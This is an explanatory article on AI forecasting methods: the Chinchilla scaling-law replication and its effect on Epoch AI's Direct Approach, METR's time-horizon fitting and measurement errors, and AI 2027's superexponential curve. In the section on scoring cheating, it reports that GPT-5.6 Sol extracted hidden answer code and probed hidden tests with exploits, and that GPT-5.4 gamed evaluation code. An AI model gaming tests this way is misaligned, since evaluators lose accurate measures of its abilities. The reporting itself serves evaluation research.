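- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- A and B set the size of the two extra losses, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

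People call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model DeepMind trained to test the results. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the published formula gives an L − E of 0.25. At that value, an ideal judge would recognise Chinchilla's writing after about 7 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would need about 380.

Training takes roughly 6ND FLOP. With a budget of C FLOP, the lowest loss comes from these choices:

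N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (C/6)^b ÷ G

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

When model size and training data are compute-optimal, L − E shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The compute required for a text of length k therefore grows as k raised to the power 1/α + 1/β. The published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, make that power 6.5, so fooling the judge with a text ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute. Barnett and Besiroglu describe the relationship between compute and k as linear, which is true only on a chart with logarithmic axes.

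### From a text length to a date

The modeller still has to choose how long an AI must be able to fool a judge. Epoch AI based its choice on scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, because an AI that could automate science would probably be transformative. A poll of its staff produced an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, or nearly four papers. The staff's median for the slowdown factor was 53, with a 70% range of about 10 to 290.

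These guesses give a spread of compute requirements that Barnett and Besiroglu treat as an upper bound, because an AI might transform science without writing like a scientist, just as a Go program can play extremely well and still be easy to tell from a human. Epoch AI's interactive version of the model adjusts for this by multiplying each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30. It also lowers the probability of requirements close to the size of existing training runs, since those runs hadn't produced transformative AI. It then projects spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress, and records the year in which effective compute passes the requirement.

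The default median has changed as Epoch AI revised the model. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives it as 2036, and Epoch AI's page now gives 2029. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised the assumed annual growth in spending on training runs from 34–91% to 146–246%, because it had decided to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. None of the revisions changed the scaling law.

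Barnett describes a simpler way to set the slowdown factor in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently over the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a factor between 10 and 50. Reasoning like this gave him a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP for transformative AI. A commenter entered both ends of that range into Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and got dates of 2029 and 2044.

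### What the replication found

In April 2024 an Epoch AI team that included Barnett and Besiroglu published *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a check of the Chinchilla formula, which was an input to their own model. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered part of it from a chart in the original paper that shows each training run as a coloured point. They converted the chart to a file format that stores each point's position and colour, then read the network size and compute from the position and the loss from the colour. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

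This gave them 245 runs. They fitted the same formula to 240 of them, leaving out five that had very little training text for their model size and unusually high losses. Including those five made the estimates less certain but didn't change the main conclusions.

| Parameter | DeepMind's fit | Corrected fit | Standard error of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
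| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The differences in E and β are statistically significant. The fivefold change in B is the largest, but it isn't significant because the estimate of B is so uncertain.

DeepMind's published formula fits the recovered data badly, mostly because of rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. For a run with 100 billion training tokens, this rounding makes the data term 13% too large.

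Even with the digits restored, the fit was significantly worse than the best one available. The remaining fault was in the fitting program, which improves its estimates step by step and stops when further improvement looks negligible. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them up. Averaging doesn't change which parameter values are best, but it makes each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the best values.

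The same mistake made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had refitted the formula to random samples of their runs to see how much the parameters varied. Each refit also stopped early, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values. The 80% interval for the exponent a ran from 0.454 to 0.455, while the corrected interval is about 50 times wider. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that achieving the original precision would have required 600,000 training runs. Their paper has a small slip in this calculation. It prints 240 × 2,116, which is about 508,000, but the stated total comes from 240 × 2,500.

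The original paper's other results gave reason to doubt the fitted formula. The formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's first two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that the formula, their third method, favoured smaller models, and attributed this to a slight curve in the data. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

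After the first version of the replication came out, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors, confirmed the averaging mistake and the early stopping.

### The effect on the forecast

The replication didn't include a new date for the Direct Approach. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explainer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024, calculated one by running Epoch AI's published notebook with both sets of parameters.

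| Output of the notebook | DeepMind's parameters | Corrected parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival date | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Probability by 2100 | 83% | 89% |
| Median compute requirement | 10^36 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |

The notebook and the interactive model use different settings. The interactive model's median was 2033 at the time, already close to the present, so it could not have shifted nearly as much. Convergence Analysis therefore presents the ten-year shift as a rough guide to the direction and size of the change, and warns against reading 2044 as an updated forecast.

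A calculation that neither Epoch AI nor Convergence Analysis published shows how much each fault contributed. It uses the equations above with a slowdown factor of 53.1 and 90% confidence, and leaves out the adjustments in the interactive model.

| Version of the formula | Compute to match one paper (5,600 tokens) | Compute to match 21,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| As printed, with rounded exponents | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 1 × 10^35 FLOP |
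| DeepMind's fit without rounding | 1 × 10^31 FLOP | 6 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Corrected fit | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 3 × 10^32 FLOP |

For a single paper, the correction lowers the requirement about 120-fold. Rounding accounts for less than a factor of two, and early stopping accounts for the rest. But rounding caused most of the error in the fit, so someone who looked only at the fit would have restored the missing digits and left nearly all of the error in the forecast.

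The corrected formula gives a lower compute requirement partly because its irreducible loss is higher, which puts existing models closer to human writing than they had seemed. Chinchilla's L − E falls from 0.25 to 0.16. That alone would be a modest change, since a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would need about 600 tokens to recognise Chinchilla instead of 380. But the corrected β is also larger, so the gap closes faster as compute grows, and the two formulas diverge more the further a forecaster extrapolates. The second of DeepMind's three methods used budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly ten orders of magnitude below the printed formula's requirement for one paper.

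The faulty fit mattered much less to developers who used the paper to plan training runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original results against several kinds of disturbance and confirmed the advice to increase network size and training text together. That advice also rested on the two methods that didn't use the fit. The Direct Approach needed the fitted formula because only the formula gives a value for the irreducible loss.

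Other researchers had copied the same parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of the cost of running models, the carbon footprint of training and the design of a small open-source model, along with two more projects by Epoch AI researchers. They also cite a popular blog post by Nostalgebraist about AI developers running out of training data. They write that many of these results may need revision. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that fitting choices can significantly change a paper's conclusions, and that papers often leave out details needed to repeat the work.

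### Guesses that matter more than the fit

Convergence Analysis also varied the two guessed inputs in the interactive model, starting from its median of 2033.

| Change | New median |
|---|---|
| 80% range for the slowdown factor narrowed from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | 2039 |
| 80% range for the slowdown factor set to 2–5 | 2076 |
| Required text length multiplied by ten | 2057 |

If the judge is better at detecting AI writing, the forecast moves later, because the AI has to imitate human writing more closely. Requiring the AI to fool the judge for the length of ten papers instead of one adds 24 years, more than twice the effect of correcting the scaling law in the notebook. Making the test easier has little effect, because the model assumes that transformative AI hasn't arrived yet.

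Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment that could narrow the uncertainty about the slowdown factor. Volunteers would see a text one word at a time and earn rewards for deciding quickly whether a person or an AI wrote it and for stating their confidence accurately. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give the factor. Epoch AI had no reliable data of this kind when it published the interactive model.

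*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), published on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, doubts that a constant slowdown describes human judges well. Judges who knew they were slow could correct for it. They probably also mistake some signs of an AI for signs of a person.

The model's treatment of uncertainty in the scaling law also has a weakness. Epoch AI gives each parameter a separate normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for β and 25 for B. The corrected β is within two standard deviations of the old value, but the corrected B is 67 standard deviations away. And the two parameters can't vary independently without contradicting the data. If β rises by 0.05 while B stays the same, the data term for a run with 100 billion tokens falls by a factor of 3.5, which DeepMind's measurements rule out.

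The equation's form may also be wrong at large scales. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on the same training runs. When the researchers fitted both formulas to a reduced set of runs and extrapolated far beyond those runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times larger. When they used the full set, the two were about equally accurate at that distance.

### Whether imitation shows ability

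Barnett acknowledges that real research includes proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and collecting data. He argues that the simplification may still be reasonable, because a paper that experts judge sound and honest presumably comes from a process that included those steps. This argument works if the judge can check the results. An AI could match the wording of real papers by inventing plausible measurements, and a judge who sees only the text might take a long time to notice.

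Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that developers have probably already trained on most of the scientific papers they can get. Training on other material could keep lowering the average loss without improving scientific ability. The estimate of required compute would then be too low for scientific work, and it would no longer be an upper bound.

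Sempere's site raises a related problem. An AI's output might be nearly perfect except for an occasional obvious flaw that gives it away, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. Loss is a poor way to detect such flaws because developers measure it on human text, where the flaws don't occur. An AI that wrote one absurd token in every thousand would have almost the same loss as one that never did, but a judge would catch it quickly.

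Another objection, from a commenter on the LessWrong version of Barnett's post, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, is that E, the irreducible loss, is only the limit for one kind of network trained in one way on one set of data. It needn't equal the unpredictability of human writing, the commenter argues, and a different design could have a different limit. The replication gives this objection some support, since refitting the same formula to much the same data raised E by 0.12, about half the gap between Chinchilla and human text under the original fit.

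### How Epoch AI regards the model

Epoch AI describes the outputs as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its authors' "all-things-considered views." When Barnett introduced the method, he wrote that it would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. He still hoped it would be a better foundation than the existing models, which he thought were probably worse.

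The interactive page lists several corrections, including one in August 2023 for a bug that produced extremely low compute requirements in a small percentage of simulations. The page still gives A as 306 instead of 406. If the program used that value, the compute requirement would fall by more than half. Barnett and Besiroglu's report also omits the exponent in the formula for G, but with the published parameters, leaving it out would change the requirement by less than 1%.

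Convergence Analysis reported in 2024 that Epoch AI intended to put the corrected scaling law into the interactive model. In March 2024, a month before the replication, Epoch AI switched off the interactive controls, and the page lists no later updates. The page still uses DeepMind's original parameters, so its median of 2029 doesn't include the correction.

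## Measurement and fitting errors in METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can already do, so a forecaster who uses them doesn't have to estimate how much compute an advanced AI needs. But each horizon comes from fitting a curve to test results, and in March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made the horizons of recent systems too long. The correction shortened them by up to 20%, which delays a typical forecast by one or two months. Changing which years are included in the trend can move the same forecast by more than a year.

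### How METR gets a time horizon

METR's current test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, report that METR typically has about four attempts per task, but no valid human time for 29% of the tasks. For those it uses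 an expert's estimate.

Each AI then attempts every task several times without help. METR fits the S-shaped curve by finding the horizon h and steepness β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A 50% horizon doesn't mean the AI has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

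METR estimates the trend by plotting the horizons of AIs that led the field at release against their release dates. The horizon axis is logarithmic, so the slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to calculate the individual horizons, so the exponential trend is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

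### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that its program hadn't been looking for the most likely curve. It had been maximising this quantity:

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well a curve accounts for the observed passes and failures. The −β² term penalises steep curves, which made the fitted curve flatter and its match to the data slightly worse. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but METR concedes that it had no good reason to flatten these curves. On 3 March it raised the constant from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

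Flattening a curve moves the horizon most when the horizon is far from the length of most of the tasks. Suppose an AI is known to succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks. If its curve has a slope β of 0.7, its 50% horizon is 7.2 hours, and lowering β to 0.6 raises the horizon to 10.1 hours. For a weaker AI that succeeds on only 20% of one-hour tasks, the same flattening shortens the horizon from 8.3 minutes to 6 minutes. If the AI succeeds on exactly half of the one-hour tasks, its horizon is one hour with either value of β.

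Recent AIs succeed on most of the suite's tasks, so the penalty lengthened their horizons. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, it produced few failures on very long tasks to offset this effect.

The penalty also tended to shorten the horizons of weak AIs, which made the trend line slightly too steep. In METR's January figures, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. If the last figure should be 20% lower, only 6.2 doublings happened in the same period, and each took about 5% longer.

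### Other assumptions METR tested

Finding one mistake made METR look for others. It refitted the data under different assumptions and focused mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was the longest at the time.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other plausible curve shapes | Up to 35% lower for recent AIs |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 h 11 min) |
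| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent AIs |
| Adjustment for noise in task lengths | 36% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 h 38 min) |
| Noise adjustment and private tasks only | 55% lower for Opus 4.6 (5 h 20 min) |
| No weighting by family, or no very short tasks | Less than 10% either way |

The shape of the curve matters because AIs sometimes fail at trivial tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there strongly affect the fit and flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. That gave Opus 4.6 a strictly better record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

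METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. The most accurate version gave all AIs the same steepness, which puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of their own, and the shared steepness beat METR's standard method on 11 of them.

The difference between public and private tasks comes from a handful of results. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5, and it succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR thinks the gain is probably real, because Opus 4.6 is generally good at optimisation problems. It also takes the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can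 matter.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data the largest values are usually too large, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR recorded. To estimate the effect on the time horizon, METR added artificial noise to the lengths and extrapolated from the resulting changes back to zero noise. This suggests that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25–40% shorter, although METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

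Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, which suggests that the published figures for the strongest AIs are too high. The revised estimates stay within METR's confidence intervals, but mainly because the intervals are so wide.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than anything in the analysis. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14. At release, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

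The shortage of hard tasks widens the confidence intervals. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR needs tasks an AI can't do to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

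The same problem existed lower down the scale. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original data, the range in which leading AIs improved during 2025. The post also warned that because the topics of those tasks were public, a developer could train an AI on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, and raise its horizon without making it more capable in general.

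One of the original paper's main authors answered criticisms like these in a January note for METR (2026). He wrote that METR had preferred a few good tasks to many poor ones, and that the number of tasks had been sufficient at first but was becoming a problem. He repeated that the slope matters more than any single horizon, and said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR found that most AIs do about equally well on public and private tasks, which partly answers the charge of gaming. But this comparison can't detect practice on similar problems, because that would help with private tasks too.

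### How METR scores cheating

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a scoring rule can matter more than any of these choices. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the AI exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also put exploits into intermediate submissions to find out what a task's hidden tests were checking.

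| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting a cheating run as a failure can make the time horizon too short, because the AI might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the AI with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

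METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading AIs. That is a sensible way to judge one AI, but a forecaster can't use the result as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

The problem affects more than one AI. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the cheating runs included. If newer AIs cheat more often, the scoring rule affects the slope of the trend as well as its latest point. METR says its prompts and task wording can influence how often an AI cheats.

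### How far each error moves a date

If the present level is Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and the milestone is a working month of 167 hours, the gap is 3.8 doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives three doubling times, depending on the first year of data in the trend. The dates below count from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

| First year of data | Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
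| 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days | January 2027 |

The next table shows how far a change in the present level would move those dates.

| Change in the present level | Doublings | At 88.6 days | At 130.8 days | At 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% reduction | 0.3 | 29 days | 42 days | 63 days |
| 12 hours to 5 h 20 min (noise adjustment, private tasks) | 1.2 | 103 days | 153 days | 229 days |
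| 5 to 66 hours (confidence interval for Opus 4.6) | 3.7 | 330 days | 487 days | 731 days |
| 11.3 to 270 hours (cheating rule for GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4.6 | 406 days | 599 days | 900 days |

METR's fitting mistake had a small effect on the forecast date. A 20% error in the level of the time horizon shifts the date by 42 days at the middle doubling time, and the 5% error in the slope shifts it by about 25 more. Using the longest doubling time instead of the shortest delays the date by 410 days.

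For a more distant milestone, ten working years (about 20,000 hours), the same choice of doubling time changes the forecast date by more than three years. A 20% error in the measured time horizon still shifts it by only 29 to 63 days.

The cheating rule, by contrast, changes the level enough to determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol has reached the milestone of a working month. Its time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours, nearly four doublings short of the milestone, to 270 hours, which is already past it.

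### Why the start year changes the doubling time

Time horizons grew faster after 2023 than before. A straight line fitted to all the data since 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones, so leaving out the early years makes the line steeper. METR's change of test suite also affected the slope.

| First year of data | Doubling time, old suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, current suite (228 tasks) |
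|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The new suite lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. With 3.8 doublings to go, shortening the doubling time from 165 to 131 days brings the forecast date forward by 131 days, about three times the effect of a 20% error in the horizon's level. METR considers the new suite better overall, but acknowledges that it had no strict rule for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The figure for 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

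The case for a late start is that the pace of AI progress really changed in 2024. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A separate METR study suggests a further speed-up at Anthropic, whose benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

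A late start is open to the objection that it relies on few AIs and a short history. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original report had already mentioned a doubling time of three to five months from 2024 on, but with only six data points to support it. The post expects the fast pace to end in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, and developers can't keep increasing its share of their compute once that share is large. Even with data from 2023 on, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so 3.8 doublings would take 205 days longer at the top of the interval than at the bottom.

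Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI, and estimated the relationship from the results instead. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

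Leading AIs crossed that range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 was released with a horizon of about 40 minutes. Some of the fast growth in the trends that start in 2023 or 2024 may therefore reflect easy doublings that won't recur. Above 30 minutes, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. The AI 2027 forecast depended heavily on a separate question, whether growth has moved to a new steady rate or is still accelerating.

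### Why 50% and 80% horizons give different dates

The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon h:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A flatter curve has a smaller β and, for a given 50% horizon, a shorter 80% horizon. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. Reaching a working month therefore takes 7.2 doublings at 80% reliability, compared with 3.8 at 50%. METR finds that both horizons grow at similar rates, so at 131 days per doubling, the forecast date moves from June 2027 to about August 2028.

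Part of that gap may come from how the curves were fitted. The regularization penalty flattened them, which generally made 80% horizons too short and made the strongest AIs' 50% horizons too long. Removing the penalty therefore made forecasts based on 80% horizons earlier and forecasts based on 50% horizons later. Using other curve shapes also lowers recent 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raises 80% horizons, by up to 100%. If horizons double every 131 days, changes of that size would delay forecasts based on 50% horizons by 81 days and bring forward those based on 80% horizons by 131 days.

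METR's test with the short tasks gives a rough idea of how much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is real. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. This narrowed the gap from 3.4 doublings to about two.

The January note warns against treating the 80% horizon as a separate measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so an AI that improves on very hard tasks can get a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on easy ones. The author agrees that a more flexible curve would be better, but says the suite has too few tasks to fit many more adjustable numbers. To measure horizons at 99% reliability, METR would need around 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths.

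### Disputes about the human times

METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, METR records three hours, though the task is probably harder than that suggests. The January note defends this by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but it accepts that counting the failures would make the measured lengths longer. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about 25%.

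*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much such choices matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to 157 days at the middle doubling time. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports METR's claim that the slope is more reliable than the level.

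Other biases would make the horizons too long. Top engineers would finish the tasks faster than the people METR hires. METR also acknowledges that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people it hires start without background knowledge of the task.

A bias in the human times changes the slope of the trend only if it grows with task length. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings in roughly 1,060 days. The calculation below uses only these two points.

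| Error in the human times | True horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 138 days | 524 days |
| All tasks recorded as twice their true length | 6 hours | 138 days | 662 days |
| Only long tasks recorded as twice their true length | 6 hours | 159 days | 761 days |

METR's January note reports a similar concern from the author's colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, so if METR consistently misjudges their length, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible error in the other direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would underestimate the length of those tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

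### Whether the tasks represent real work

A larger dispute concerns work unlike METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have results a program can check. METR's January note reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. But METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, so a forecaster could keep the slope of the software trend and use a lower starting level.

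The writer Ramez Naam also disputes the slope in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own research, and finds that AI can handle only much shorter tasks there than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. If that continues, a forecast of when AI can do real research will need a slower growth rate as well as a lower starting level. But the growth data cover only a few months at one company, and METR's own results from 2025 show how much a trend can depend on the tasks used to measure it.

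METR published a new round of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the AIs were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

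## The AI 2027 growth curve that reaches infinity in a fixed time

The timelines forecast that accompanied AI 2027 in April 2025 extends METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. In 40–45% of its simulated runs, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. A horizon that grows like this becomes infinite after a fixed number of months, however short it is at the start. Critics considered the curve unjustified. The forecasters admitted they had explained it badly but still expect growth to speed up, and METR's data can't yet show who is right.

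### How the forecast works

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder for its own use. Jurkovic was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch added their own estimates. Under the full definition of a superhuman coder, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human research engineers, and each must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

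The forecast uses two methods. The time-horizon method extends METR's trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The benchmarks-and-gaps method first estimates when an AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those problems and real work at an AI company.

| Median (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
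|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland gave more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps method than to the time-horizon method. He allowed about 18 months, at the 2024 pace of progress, for AI to reach a time horizon of several weeks. He then added about 24 months for six further gaps: large codebases, vague instructions, several projects at once, company-specific skills, cost and speed, and unknown obstacles. The growth curve affects only the first 18 months, so it matters less than in the time-horizon method.

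For the RE-Bench step, the write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal found that the program didn't use this fit. It used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland said the fit had informed those ranges, and he later clarified this in the write-up.

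The time-horizon method uses METR's 80% horizons, starting from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading system at the time. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work. He raised this to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed weren't the best. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose one and a half working months, or 240 hours. He noted that METR's human testers reached a horizon of about 90 minutes under the same scoring, so an AI might outperform people long before it could do ten-year tasks.

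The program also adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems internally than they release. Then it picks the shape of the growth at random:

- Exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, has a weight of 45% for Lifland and 50% for Jurkovic.
- Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, has a weight of 45% for Lifland and 40% for Jurkovic.
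- Subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% more time than the last, has a weight of 10% for both.

The program then shortens every run to allow for AI speeding up research, so even the "exponential" runs accelerate. A coding error made this effect too strong. The calculations below leave out the speedup to show what the growth curve does by itself.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

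Call the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling shortens α. The second doubling takes T₀(1 − α), the third takes T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The total time for n doublings is a geometric series:

time for n doublings = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T₀/α. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, that limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

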